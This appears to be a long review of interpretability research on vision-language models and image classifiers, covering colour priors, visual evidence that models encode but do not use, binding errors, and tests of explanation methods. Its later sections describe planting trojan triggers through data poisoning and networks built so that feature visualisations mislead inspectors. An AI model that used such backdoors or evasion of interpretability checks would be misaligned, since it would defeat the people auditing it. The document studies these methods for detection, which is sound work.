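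In Qwen-VL 7B, the effect is spread over many heads, and 85 percent of the answers that flipped needed more than one head to flip them. In PaliGemma 3B, one head alone flipped 59 percent of answers. A few of the selected heads, in the last layers, directly raise the score of a colour word, while most of the earlier ones affect the answer indirectly. In the Qwen and LLaVA models, the selected heads shift attention from the picture to the text when the question is about the usual colour. In PaliGemma they don't, so the models produce the same behaviour in different ways.

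A simpler reading of the ablation result is that some of these heads carry the meaning of the word "usually". Without it, the model would treat the question as one about the strawberry in the image and answer "blue". The same ablation would hardly affect a question that already asks about the image. Lietzow and colleagues acknowledge that their contrast may partly reflect how the model handles the two questions.

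As a check, the researchers kept the question fixed and patched between pictures with normal and altered colours. In three of the five models, disabling the heads this identified flipped answers about the picture *more* often than answers about usual colours. In Qwen-VL 3B, the rates were 40.6 and 1.4 percent. The researchers stress that 40.6 percent is still well below the 68 to 96 percent in the main experiment. But the result shows that reporting a colour from the picture can depend on particular heads, so "default" may be too strong a word.

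The heads aren't specific to colour. Lietzow and colleagues repeated the search with strange scenes, such as a snowplough clearing sand, and found most of the same heads again, including all 12 in PaliGemma 10B. Disabling the heads selected from these scenes flipped 38 to 59 percent of answers about what is generally true and 4 to 14 percent of answers about the picture, though there were only 17 to 33 scenes per model. Again, one question contained "generally" and the other "here", so heads that respond to this kind of word would turn up in both searches.

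### Why the two results are compatible

In the counting tests, models give the usual number when the picture shows another. Stored knowledge seems too strong there but too weak in the colour tests, where models give the colour in the picture when the question asks for the usual one. These results are compatible because the tests ask for different things. "How many legs does this dog have?" asks about the picture, so the usual number is wrong. "What color is a strawberry usually?" asks for stored knowledge, so the correct answer is "red" whatever colour the picture shows.

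Lietzow and colleagues also analysed only pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly, between 73 and 212 of 467 depending on the model, so none of the answers they traced was a mistake. The heads they found explain how a model recalls that strawberries are red when shown a blue one, but this doesn't show that they also cause a model to say that a five-legged dog has four legs.

Number is also harder to read from a picture than colour. A model can tell that a strawberry is blue from almost any patch of it, but to tell that a dog has five legs, it has to find each leg and distinguish it from the others. The same model could therefore rely on the picture for colour and on stored knowledge for number.

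One could easily check whether the heads matter for counting by disabling them and asking how many legs the five-legged dog has. If the answer changed from "four" to "five", the same heads would probably be involved in both cases. If it stayed "four", that would suggest the error has another source. A change to "three" or "seven" would show only that disabling the heads had disrupted the model.

### When the model reports the usual colour instead of the one it sees

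Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, studied an error closer to the one about legs, in which a model shown a blue banana and asked its colour answers "yellow". They tested ten VLMs with up to 72 billion parameters on pictures from the same collection that Lietzow and colleagues used. The visible colour had a higher final score than the usual colour in 58 percent of pictures for the weakest model and 96 percent for the strongest. They argue that the models register the visible colour but answer from stored knowledge, since the activations distinguished altered from normal pictures about equally well whether the answer was right or wrong.

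Their patching experiment replaced a model's activations for a picture of a blue banana with those for a yellow one. Doing this at every input position changed 60 to 84 percent of answers from the visible colour to the usual one. Replacing only the activations at image positions had nearly the same effect in most models, while replacing only those at text positions changed at most 2 percent of answers. No patch changed an answer from the usual colour to the visible one.

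These results show that information about colour passes through the picture positions at the patched layer, but they are less informative about the error. Replacing all the activations that represent a blue banana with those that represent a yellow one is much like swapping the pictures, which makes "yellow" the right answer. The lack of changes in the other direction is also unsurprising, because the activations came from a yellow banana and contained nothing that would favour "blue". Studying the error itself would require starting with a run in which the model wrongly answers "yellow" and finding the replacement that makes it answer "blue".

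When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched only the last position, no more than 1 percent of answers changed from the visible colour to the usual one. Lietzow and colleagues found strong effects at that position, with the decisive activity in the second half of the network. The likely reason for the difference is that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched at a different stage, probably before much of the information about colour had moved to the last position.

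They also tried to correct the error. For three of the models, they calculated the average difference between activations for altered and normal pictures and added it to the activations of new pictures in an early layer. This raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.4 points, and a more selective version based on sparse autoencoders raised it by 2.0 to 3.8 points. These gains are about as small as those from the warning and the attention test in *CounterCount*.

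Nooralahzadeh and colleagues covered colour and size but not number, so nobody has yet traced the counting error in this way. The warning used by Alzahrani and colleagues offers a starting point. Across the 554 altered pictures, it corrected about 24 more answers than it spoiled on average, so a model sometimes answers "four" without the warning and "five" with it for the same picture. Patching between those two runs, one head at a time, would show which heads turn a wrong count into a right one. Pictures where the warning made no difference would serve as a comparison, because heads that only respond to its wording should respond there too.

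## Visual information that is encoded but not used

Some VLMs that miscount legs or misname colours seem to have the right answer in their activations. Successful and failed probes both have more than one possible explanation, so decoding a dog's fifth leg from the activations doesn't prove that the model detected the leg but didn't use that information.

Suppose someone shows a VLM a red traffic light and asks what colour it is, and the VLM answers "green". The information that the light is red could be in any of four states.

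| State | What happened to "red" | Can the chosen method read it? | Does altering it change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | The encoder lost it, perhaps because the lamp covers only a few pixels | No | There is nothing to alter |
| Unreadable | The activations contain it in a form the method can't extract | No | Possibly |
| Unused | It is readable, but the answer doesn't depend on it | Yes | No |
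| Misused | The answer depends on it in the wrong way, for instance because the model assigns "red" to a parked car and the car's green to the light | Yes | Yes |

When an attempt to read visual information from a model's activations fails, the information may be absent, or it may be present in a form the method can't read. Intervening on the activations is the only way to determine whether the model ignores information or misuses it. The diagnosis can also differ between parts of a model, because information that is readable in the encoder's output may be gone by the last layers of the language model.

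### Encoders that outperform the models built on them

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared vision encoders with the VLMs that contain them. The six tasks depend more on seeing than on knowledge, such as judging depth or deciding which of four marked points corresponds to a reference point. They read the solution directly from the encoder's output, then gave the full VLM the same task as a multiple-choice question. The VLMs did much worse than their encoders, often no better than chance. They also found this gap in common open VLMs whose encoders had been trained together with the language model.

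Fu and colleagues tested several places where the performance could have been lost. Probes were about as accurate at every layer of the VLM as they were on the encoder, which suggests that the visual information did not decay on its way through the model. Placing up to ten trainable vectors in front of the prompt and tuning them for the task improved the results only a little, which suggests that the wording of the question was not the main problem. Finally, they trained the encoder, the projector and the language model separately. Training the language model helped most, and it also did most to correct the VLM's bias towards particular answer letters. Without that training, the VLMs' choices partly reflected what they would have answered with no image.

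For these tasks, the results make it unlikely that the information was absent. It is less clear whether the language model could have used the information but didn't, or had never learned how. A direct readout is built for one task, such as matching points, while a VLM must have learned to match points from its general training. Training the language model on the task may therefore have taught it a new skill, rather than only helping it use one it already had.

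*Vision language models are blind* (2024) found that linear probes on the encoders of two small VLMs solved a task about two circles and another about counting line crossings, with at least 99.47 percent accuracy on each. But VLMs made many errors on such tasks.

*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025), by contrast, found that visual information does not stay equally readable throughout the language model. The study probed the vectors that attention heads can copy from the image patches. On segmentation tasks, which require marking out the area an object covers, the information in these vectors grew over the first two thirds of the model and then dropped steeply. The two studies used different tasks and read different activations, so both may be right. The late drop also might not affect the answer, because the necessary information could already have been copied to the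 position that produces it.

A probe's poor performance on the encoder's output doesn't prove that the information is absent either. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) selectively disabled self-attention in three VLMs with CLIP-based encoders, so that each image vector contained less information about the surrounding parts of the image. The language models largely made up for the loss. A probe applied to one patch at a time could therefore miss information that the language model can work out from several patches together.

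### The logit lens

A language model chooses its next word by multiplying its final activation vector **h** by a matrix **W** that has one row for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary:

scores = **W** **h**

The logit lens applies the same matrix to a vector from an earlier layer. This can work because the residual stream builds up gradually, so the earlier vector may already point towards the word that the last layer's vector would produce. The method also works on image patches, although the model never produces a word at those positions.

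*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of such readings from LLaVA-1.6. Image patches showing a plate gave no sensible word in the early layers, but gave "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers on. For a hat and a bowl, the object's name was already the top word in the earliest layers.

The logit lens needs no training, so unlike a probe it can't pick up accidental patterns in labelled examples. But it can miss information in early layers, which may be stored in directions that the output matrix doesn't decode. That is probably why Lee and colleagues could read "dog" in much earlier layers with the Jacobian lens than with the logit lens.

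### VELens

Veikherman and colleagues wanted to know what share of a VLM's errors occur even though the visual evidence is there. They used 6,074 photographs with labelled objects, asked the model about the colour, material or shape of one object, and gave it a list of possible answers. Their method, VELens (Visual Evidence Lens), relaxes the logit lens by comparing the right answer only with rival answers. For a question about the colour of a yellow car, it works as follows.

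1. The logit lens ranks the whole vocabulary for every patch inside a box around the car, at every layer of the language model.
2. Each patch gets a rank score, which is the share of rival colour words that rank below the right one:

   rank score = (rivals ranked below "yellow") / (all rivals)

3. VELens averages the scores over the patches in the box, which leaves one number per layer.
4. A logistic regression, a simple classifier that outputs a probability, combines these numbers and decides whether the evidence for "yellow" is there. Its training examples are attributes that annotators marked as present or absent.
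5. A second probe checks that the model has located the car. The evidence counts as encoded only if both probes find what they are looking for.

If "yellow" ranks 400th in the vocabulary for some patch but above nine of the ten other colours, its rank score is 0.9. The plain logit lens would show only the top word, which might be "wheel", and not the colour.

The image patches come before the question in the model's input, and each position can draw only on earlier ones, so the patch activations can't contain information from the question or the list of answers. In tests on new photographs, the best combination of probes scored a present attribute higher than an absent one in 95 percent of random pairs for LLaVA-1.6 and 91 percent for Qwen2.5-VL. Both models have about seven billion parameters.

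#### The bounds

The probes sometimes miss evidence and sometimes raise a false alarm, so the share of errors in which they find evidence isn't the true share. Veikherman and colleagues derive bounds on the true share by altering the photographs in two ways that leave the right answer unchanged. One alteration makes the object stand out more, and the other makes it harder to see. Among the errors, let *d* be the share in which the probe finds evidence on the original photographs, *d*₊ the share after highlighting the object and *d*₋ the share after degrading it. Then

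1 − (1 − *d*) / (1 − *d*₋) ≤ true share ≤ *d* / *d*₊

In a hypothetical example, the probe finds evidence in 80 percent of errors. That rate rises to 95 percent when the object is highlighted and falls to 20 percent when it is blurred.

lower bound = 1 − 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.75

upper bound = 0.80 / 0.95 ≈ 0.84

The lower bound comes from the 20 percent of errors in which the probe found nothing. After blurring, the probe finds nothing 80 percent of the time. If it does so at least as often when the evidence really is missing, then evidence was missing in at most 0.20 / 0.80, or 25 percent, of the errors, because a larger share would have made the probe find nothing in more than 20 percent of them. The evidence was therefore present in at least 75 percent of the errors.

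The upper bound uses the probe's successes in the same way. It assumes that the probe finds genuine evidence at least as often as it finds evidence after highlighting. If evidence were present in 90 percent of the errors, the probe would have found it in at least 0.95 × 90 = 85.5 percent of them, but the probe found evidence in only 80 percent.

In the actual experiment, the researchers degraded the object with random noise and highlighted it by blurring everything else.

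| | Errors with evidence encoded (estimate) | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 84.4% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 70.0% | 61.0% |

Highlighting hardly changed the probe's results, so the upper bounds are not very informative. Veikherman and colleagues conclude that most of these errors occur because the models fail to use visual information they have encoded.

#### How far the assumption can bend

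The lower bound depends on an assumption about how often the probe gives false alarms, which Veikherman and colleagues argue for but do not test. They reason that a noisy picture still contains some evidence, so the probe should respond to it at least as often as when there is no evidence. The published figures imply that the probe still detected evidence in about 31 percent of LLaVA's errors and about 23 percent of Qwen's after noise was added, so the assumption is that false alarms are no more common than this.

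If the encoder has lost a stop sign's colour but kept its shape, the patches may still favour "red" because stop signs are usually red. The probe would then detect "red" even though the signal didn't come from the sign's colour. The noisy pictures would underestimate this kind of false alarm, because noise over the whole sign would hide its shape as well.

False alarms would overturn the conclusion if they were so common that evidence was actually present in fewer than half of the errors. The probe would have to raise a false alarm in more than 69 percent of the cases without evidence for LLaVA, and in more than 40 percent for Qwen. The rate for LLaVA is hard to believe of a probe that does so well on labelled attributes, but the rate for Qwen is more plausible.

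The lower bound of 77.5 percent also depends on the amount of noise. Veikherman and colleagues chose a noise level of 30 percent because it visibly degraded the object but left it recognisable. Heavier noise would have raised the bound, and lighter noise would have lowered it.

The study lacks a more basic check, which is to probe for the model's wrong answer as well as the correct one. If the patches on a red traffic light ranked both "red" and "green" above the other colours, the probe might find evidence for each. The model's information would then be ambiguous, and it would be misleading to describe the error as a failure to use the evidence for "red".

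Some answers marked wrong may be correct, because the researchers merged the original labels into 11 colours, 15 materials and 5 shapes to keep the lists of answers short. "Off white" became gray while "beige" became white, and "octagonal" became triangular. A model that calls an off-white wall white is therefore marked wrong. The patches on such a wall probably also support gray to some extent, so VELens may well count the answer as a failure to use encoded evidence. Recalculating the shares without the photographs that have merged labels would show how much this matters.

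#### Turning up attention to the object

If a model encodes the evidence but doesn't use it, making the model attend more to the object should help. Veikherman and colleagues multiplied the attention weight of the patches in the object's box by about 7.4 in every layer and head. After the weights are rescaled to sum to one, an object that received 10 percent of a head's attention would receive 45 percent. This corrected 25.2 percent of the errors in which VELens had found evidence and 12 percent of those in which it hadn't. It also made just under 5 percent of the correct answers wrong.

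The difference is evidence that VELens measures something relevant to the answer. But three quarters of the errors with evidence remained, so a lack of attention to the object can't be the only cause. In *CounterCount*, extra attention to the counted parts raised accuracy by only 3.3 points. Some of the corrections in the 12 percent may be luck, particularly for shapes, where there were only four other answers to switch to. Others probably involve evidence that was present but that VELens couldn't detect.

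Objects with detectable evidence may just be larger or clearer, and so might benefit more from any change that favours them. Comparing objects of the same size would help rule this out, as would boosting attention to an equally large area elsewhere in the picture.

*Seeing but Not Believing* (2026) found that deeper layers often attend to the part of the image with the relevant evidence even when the answer is wrong, which again suggests that the problem isn't only where the model attends. It then used that attention in a related method that highlights the region without needing anyone to mark the object. This improved accuracy in models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families.

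### A patching experiment with almost no effect

Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, tested more directly whether readable information affects the answer. The study used POPE, a benchmark of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" In the version used, the absent objects are ones commonly found with the objects in the picture. The study covered 200 errors from each of LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B.

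Zhang applied the logit lens at the last position of the input, where the model produces its answer. Zhang counted the right answer to a missed question as encoded if the right word, "yes" or "no", was the top word in at least one of the middle layers. This was true of 74.5 percent of errors for LLaVA, 91.0 percent for Qwen and 68.5 percent for InternVL3. The standard is lenient, since one layer out of 12 to 21 is enough, and a reading that switched between the two words would always pass.

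Zhang used activation patching to test whether the readable answer affected the model's output. Zhang took activations from donor runs on pictures that the model had answered correctly, and checked whether patching them in made the wrong answer right. The table gives the results of replacing a whole layer's activation at one position.

| Model | Answers corrected | Upper end of the 95% confidence interval |
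|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0 of 50 | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0 of 44 | 8.0% |
| InternVL3 | 1 of 50 (best layer and position) | 10.6% |

Zhang concludes that the encoded answer has no causal effect on the model's final answer, but the samples are too small to rule out a modest effect. If patching corrected 3 percent of answers overall, a sample of 50 pairs would still contain no corrections about 22 percent of the time. Counting only changed answers also misses partial effects, which a restoration score would capture.

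Zhang also patched single attention heads. For Qwen, the study reports 12,600 patched runs, none of which corrected an error. But each combination of layer, position and head had only about 50 pairs, close to the earlier 44, so the test could miss a small effect from a single head. The coverage is also uncertain because the paper describes 21 layers, 3 positions, 32 heads and 50 pairs, which would come to 100,800 runs, eight times the reported number.

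#### The donors carried the wrong answer

The choice of donor pictures is a bigger problem than the sample size. Zhang used only donors whose correct answer was the opposite of the failed picture's correct answer, so that transferring a donor's own answer couldn't look like a correction.

This precaution undermines the test because there are only two possible answers. Suppose there is a chair in the picture and the model wrongly answers "no". The donor must then be a picture where the correct answer is "no" and the model answered "no". Zhang therefore pasted an activation from one "no" run into another and looked for a "yes". Even if the patched activation completely controlled the answer, there would be no reason to expect a correction, as with the yellow-banana activations that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used. The near-absence of corrections is therefore very weak evidence about whether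 the model uses the encoded answer.

A better experiment would start from a picture for which the model correctly says "yes" and patch in the same kind of "no" activation. If the answer stayed "yes" however the middle layers were changed, that would be good evidence that those layers don't control it. Another option is to weaken the readable "yes" in the failed run and measure whether the final score for "yes" falls.

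Replacing the output of one head, head 2 in layer 20 of InternVL3, did correct 13 of 50 answers in one sample and 16 of 50 in a second. Zhang takes this as proof that the method can find a causal head when there is one. But the donors favoured the wrong answer, so the replacement may have helped by removing something harmful rather than by supplying the right answer. Random noise of the same strength corrected 7 of the 50 answers in the second sample, and setting the head's output to zero corrected 5. The same replacement in the neighbouring head corrected none, so the location matters.

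#### Middle layers that always favour "yes"

Zhang's readings could also be explained by the middle layers favouring "yes" whatever the picture shows. The layers would then appear to encode the right answer whenever the model wrongly said "no", but never when it wrongly said "yes".

That is close to what Zhang found. The middle layers showed "yes" in 95 to 100 percent of the errors where the model answered "no", and showed "no" in fewer than 5 percent of the errors where it answered "yes". If the middle layers showed "yes" every time, regardless of the image, the pattern would be nearly the same. The number of wrong "no" answers can also be used to predict the overall rate.

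| Model | Errors where the model said "no" | Predicted rate if the middle layers always said "yes" | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 148 of 200 | 74% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 158 of 200 | 79% | 91.0% |
| InternVL3 | 84 of 200 | 42% | 68.5% |

The constant "yes" predicts LLaVA's result almost exactly. The reported rates for the other two models are higher than predicted, but they conflict with the study's own counts. Zhang lists 100 of InternVL3's 200 errors as having no readable right answer, so the rate can be at most 50 percent, yet the reported rate is 68.5 percent. For Qwen, the maximum would be 88 percent.

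Zhang's attempts to correct the errors fit the same explanation. In LLaVA, adding the middle-layer scores to the final ones corrected 122 of the 142 wrong "no" answers in which "yes" had been readable, and none of the 51 wrong "yes" answers. It also corrected 6 of 7 errors in which the right answer had not been readable. A general push towards "yes" would produce all three results. In Qwen, an instruction to say "yes" when in doubt corrected 31 of 158 wrong "no" answers and none of the 42 wrong "yes" answers.

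The paper reports no control with blank or swapped pictures, which would be the simplest check. If the middle layers still showed "yes" after swapping the picture with the chair for one of an empty field, the reading would not depend on the chair. Reading the middle layers in runs where the model correctly says "no" would also help.

VELens doesn't have this weakness, because its questions have 5 to 15 possible answers and it reads patches that come before the question. Its evidence that visual information is often encoded is therefore stronger than Zhang's. Neither study establishes that the information goes unused, since the attention test only shows that the model can sometimes make better use of it.

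### Right features, wrong object

In some errors, the model uses what is in the picture but combines it wrongly. Shown a red square and a green circle, it may report a red circle. People make the same mistake when they see a scene only briefly, and psychologists call the difficulty of keeping each object's features together the binding problem. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024) proposed that this problem also explains why VLMs do badly with several objects at once. When counting objects or searching for a particular one, the models of the time had limits much like those of people forced to answer quickly.

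The problem arises if a model represents an object as the sum of its features. Adding up the vectors for the two objects gives

(red + square) + (green + circle) = (red + circle) + (green + square)

so the total is the same for two different scenes. A model with a separate, unrelated vector for every combination would avoid this, but it would have to learn "red square" and "red circle" without any help from what they share. Real VLMs keep a vector for each patch, so the total isn't all they have, but they still have to match the right patches to the question.

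Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, tested whether such overlap goes along with errors. They worked with Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B. For each of 36 combinations of colour and shape, they took the average activation of the patches showing it, subtracted the overall average and scaled the result to length 1. They call this a concept vector. The overlap between two combinations is the cosine similarity of their vectors:

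overlap = **v**₁ · **v**₂

The overlap between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Combinations that shared a colour or a shape overlapped more than those that shared neither.

The models then saw pictures with 2 to 40 coloured shapes and answered questions such as "Is there a purple heart in the image?" For every picture, the researchers found the shape that overlapped most with the one the question asked about. They grouped the pictures by this overlap and calculated the accuracy in each group. The table gives the correlation between overlap and accuracy.

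| | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target in the picture | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.97 |
| Target not in the picture | −0.83 | −0.88 | −0.69 |

The models were more likely to miss a purple heart when the picture also contained similar shapes. They were also more likely to report a purple heart that wasn't there when the picture contained only, for example, a purple star and a blue heart.

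These correlations are so high partly because they compare group averages, which removes most of the variation between individual pictures. The number of shapes may also contribute, since a picture with 40 shapes is more likely than one with 2 to include something similar to the target, and is harder to search even if it doesn't. Comparing pictures with the same number of shapes would separate the effect of similarity from the effect of number.

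Visual similarity alone might explain the errors, because shapes whose concept vectors overlap also look more alike. A second task, in which models chose which of several coloured squares was closest to a given colour, provides some evidence against this. Overlap between concept vectors predicted a model's confidence better than distance on a standard colour wheel did, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.84 against 0.60 to 0.66. The two measures predicted which square the model chose about equally well. The colour wheel is only a rough guide to how similar colours look, though, and a better measure of visual similarity might predict confidence just as well as overlap does.

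#### Directions that a model actually uses

Savietto and colleagues also checked by steering whether the models use these vectors. To make a model treat red as blue, they measured how strongly each activation **h** pointed along the red vector, removed that part and added the same amount of blue:

**h**′ = **h** − (**h** · **v**red) **v**red + (**h** · **v**red) **v**blue

Qwen then described a red rose in a photograph as blue. Across 300 such changes to photographs of real objects, the models named the new colour 85 to 96 percent of the time.

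They repeated the experiment with directions taken from probes they had trained to detect each colour. Steering along these directions changed the answer in only 3.7 percent of cases for both Qwen and Gemma, but in 61.1 percent for InternVL. A probe can evidently learn a direction that reveals a colour but isn't the one the model's answer depends on. So when a study finds information with a probe, changes it along the probe's direction and sees no effect, the model may still be using that information along a different direction.

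Steering shows that the concept vectors influence the answer, but not that their overlap causes the search errors, because changing red into blue doesn't change how much the vectors overlap. Testing whether overlap is the cause would require reducing the overlap between two vectors inside the model, keeping both concepts recognisable, and counting the errors again.

#### Overlapping features or lost positions

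*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) adds a possible link between overlap and error. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B searched for an object such as a green T, it attended mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target. A model that attends to a green L and a red T will find both "green" and "T" even if the picture contains no green T.

*Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) gives position a larger role. According to this account, VLMs track objects with internal position IDs, which work a bit like numbered slots, and use an object's ID to look up its colour or shape. Early layers mainly represent features, and intermediate layers mainly represent positions. Binding errors are more common when objects share features, which the study attributes to less distinct position IDs. It presents its successful interventions on the IDs as causal evidence that degraded IDs contribute to the errors.

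The two accounts may describe different stages of one process, because shared features could make the position IDs hard to tell apart. If restoring the IDs prevents errors while the features overlap as much as before, overlap causes errors mainly through the IDs. If many errors remain, overlap must also cause them in some other way.

Binding errors may also account for some of what VELens classifies as unused evidence. The photographs in that study show more than 17 objects on average. A model that calls a red traffic light green because of the tree behind it has still encoded the red, so VELens would count the error as a failure to use it. Veikherman and colleagues removed pictures in which two objects of the same kind had different attributes, but this would not exclude a picture of a red light in front of a green tree. Their data could be used to check whether the models' wrong answers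 match the colour of a nearby object more often than chance would predict.

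## How reliable the inferred causes are

Suppose a vision-language model often calls red traffic lights green when a tree is behind them, and a researcher concludes that the model gives the light the colour of the tree. That conclusion is sound only if four things are true.

| Premise | Evidence for it | Traffic-light example |
|---|---|---|
| The pattern is real | Checked labels, new images and a comparison group | On new photographs, the model fails more often on red lights in front of trees than on equally large red lights in front of grey buildings |
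| The proposed mechanism predicts the pattern | A prediction made before the test, preferably about the wrong answer as well as the error rate | With the tree repainted blue, the model should often answer "blue" |
| No serious rival predicts it equally well | Images for which the explanations predict different answers | If leaves just make the lamp hard to see and the model guesses, it should rarely guess "blue", because traffic lights are never blue |
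| The intervention changed only what was intended | A control that repeats the intervention without the intended change | Repainting the tree in its original green should leave the answer at "green" |

If each premise had a 90 percent chance of being true, given that the ones above it were true, the probability of all four would be

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

A researcher can therefore be fairly sure of every step and still have a one in three chance of being wrong about the cause. More photographs can make it almost certain that the pattern is real, but they can't rule out an explanation nobody has thought of. Interventions also go wrong in ways that are easy to miss, as with the grid lines in shuffled photographs and the donor activations that already favoured the wrong answer.

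### Planted shortcuts

Nobody knows the true cause of most natural errors, so it is hard to say how often researchers infer the wrong cause. One way to find out is to train a model with a known fault and see whether a method for inferring causes identifies it.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) considers users who don't know what they are looking for. Its example is an engineer who receives a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays by relying on a hospital's tag, and who has no reason to suspect the tag.

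They planted three kinds of shortcut in X-rays and photographs of dogs: a tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. In X-rays of hands, for example, they put a hospital tag on all the training pictures of children before puberty. To check that a model had learned the shortcut, they took pictures that it assigned to other classes, added the tag and counted how many switched to the planted class:

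spurious score = (pictures that switch to the planted class) / (pictures tested)

Models with a score above 0.85 served as faulty models. Models that scored below 0.1 for every shortcut and class served as normal ones.

Adebayo and colleagues tested three types of explanation. Feature attribution produces a heat map of the pixels that most affect the model's answer. Concept activation estimates how much a user-chosen concept, such as "tag", affects the model's prediction of a class. Training point ranking lists the training pictures that most affected the answer.

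The table shows how similar the heat maps were for models with a planted tag, using the simplest of four attribution methods. Adebayo and colleagues treat similarity values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak and those above 0.75 as high. The ideal map highlights only the tag.

| Comparison | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model's map and the ideal map, tag in picture | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
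| Normal model's map and the ideal map, tag in picture | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Faulty and normal models' maps, no tag in picture | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

A highlighted tag is poor evidence of a shortcut. The heat maps highlight the tag almost as clearly when the model ignores it as when the model relies on it, and for dogs they highlight it slightly more clearly when the model ignores it. The same caution applies to the heat maps that highlighted the watermark on ImageNet's cartons.

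The bottom row represents the engineer who looks only at pictures without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps won't alert her. This doesn't quite follow from the numbers alone, because a similarity of 0.37 means the two models' maps differ noticeably. But she has only the faulty model, so she can't make that comparison, and two normal models trained separately might differ just as much.

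All the heat-map methods performed poorly on the blurred background. Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name. It raised fewer false alarms, but it also missed the blur.

In a separate study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts. The table gives median ratings.

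| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who received both a warning and concept activation scores rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, people who saw heat maps or concept scores rated the faulty model one point lower than the normal one, so the explanations may have raised some doubt. But a one-point difference is weak evidence. People who received a warning but no explanation rated the faulty model one point higher than the normal one.

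*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) builds on this work and argues, more optimistically, that some explanations of this kind may reveal shortcuts the user doesn't know about. More recent methods that run their own experiments, such as the agent SAIA, find many planted causes. But they can miss causes when there are several, as the tests of SAIA and Alavi's experiments with eight marks showed.

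### Planted triggers

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 "trojans" (learned links between a trigger and a wrong label) in a ResNet-50. They did this by training the network further on ImageNet with a small share of altered or relabelled pictures, which lowered its ordinary accuracy by 2.9 points.

| Type of trigger | Example | Share of training pictures changed | How often the triggers worked |
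|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley face turns any picture into a "bullfrog" | 1 in 3,000 | 92–98% |
| Style | Elephant-skin style turns any picture into "ice cream" | 1 in 3,000 | 82–100% |
| Natural object | A fork turns any picture into a "cicada" | About 1 in 1,500 | 31–43% |

In the first test, on pictures that contained a patch trigger, most of the 16 heat-map methods struggled to locate the patch any better than a simple edge detector did.

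Users usually don't have a picture that contains the trigger. Feature synthesis tools don't need one, because they construct an image from scratch that makes the network give a chosen answer. The most successful ones adjust an image generator's internal representation until the patch it produces makes the network answer, for example, "cicada". A new variant, SNAFUE, then searches for real photographs that the network represents similarly to these patches, and keeps those that fool the network best when pasted into other pictures.

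Casper and colleagues tested nine synthesis tools with 1,000 people. For each trojan, participants saw images a tool had produced and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would have been right 12.5 percent of the time. With any single tool, people chose the right trigger no more than half the time on average. Showing the images from all nine tools together worked best, though not by a statistically significant margin. None of the tools recovered the style triggers.

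These conditions made the task easier than real debugging. The tools already had the right target label, and participants knew that the trigger was one of eight options. An engineer with an ordinary ImageNet classifier would have to consider 1,000 possible labels and an unlimited number of triggers.

### Do planted causes resemble natural ones?

Casper and colleagues warn that trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, so they may be much easier to find than natural faults. For example, adding the carton watermark to all of ImageNet's validation photographs raised ResNet-50's average probability of "carton" by only 7.6 points, so its spurious score was probably below 0.1. Adebayo and colleagues would then have classed the network as normal for this signal, even though the watermark raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points.

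Most planted causes are also independent of everything else in the picture. A researcher can add a tag to an X-ray without changing the bones, whereas sand in a real photograph tends to come with bright light, an open horizon and few fences. A method that finds the tag might still be unable to tell which part of a beach scene causes the errors.

However, natural shortcuts may be easier to find when they are intuitive. Many people would guess that a model associates sand with camels, but nobody would guess that it associates a smiley face with bullfrogs. SAIA also did worse on counterintuitive dependences. Tests with planted shortcuts may therefore underestimate how well people find shortcuts that make sense to them, and overestimate how well they find weak or subtle ones.

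A better test would plant shortcuts of different strengths. In the X-ray example, one could vary the share of pictures in one class that carry the tag from 60 to 100 percent, train a model on each version, and plot how often users find the fault at each spurious score. The curve would show how strong a shortcut has to be before a method can be expected to reveal it.

### Misleading pictures of what a unit detects

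Some of the synthesis tools used feature visualisation, which starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels to make a chosen unit in the network as active as possible. If the resulting picture shows feathers, researchers often infer that the unit detects feathers. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks in which this inference fails.

One of their designs combines a feather unit *F*, a donut unit *D* and a small classifier *E*, which gives 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for a synthetic visualisation. In simplified form, with *k* as a very large number, three more units compute

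*B* = max(0, *D* − *kE*)

*C* = max(0, *F* − *k*(1 − *E*))

*A* = *B* + *C*

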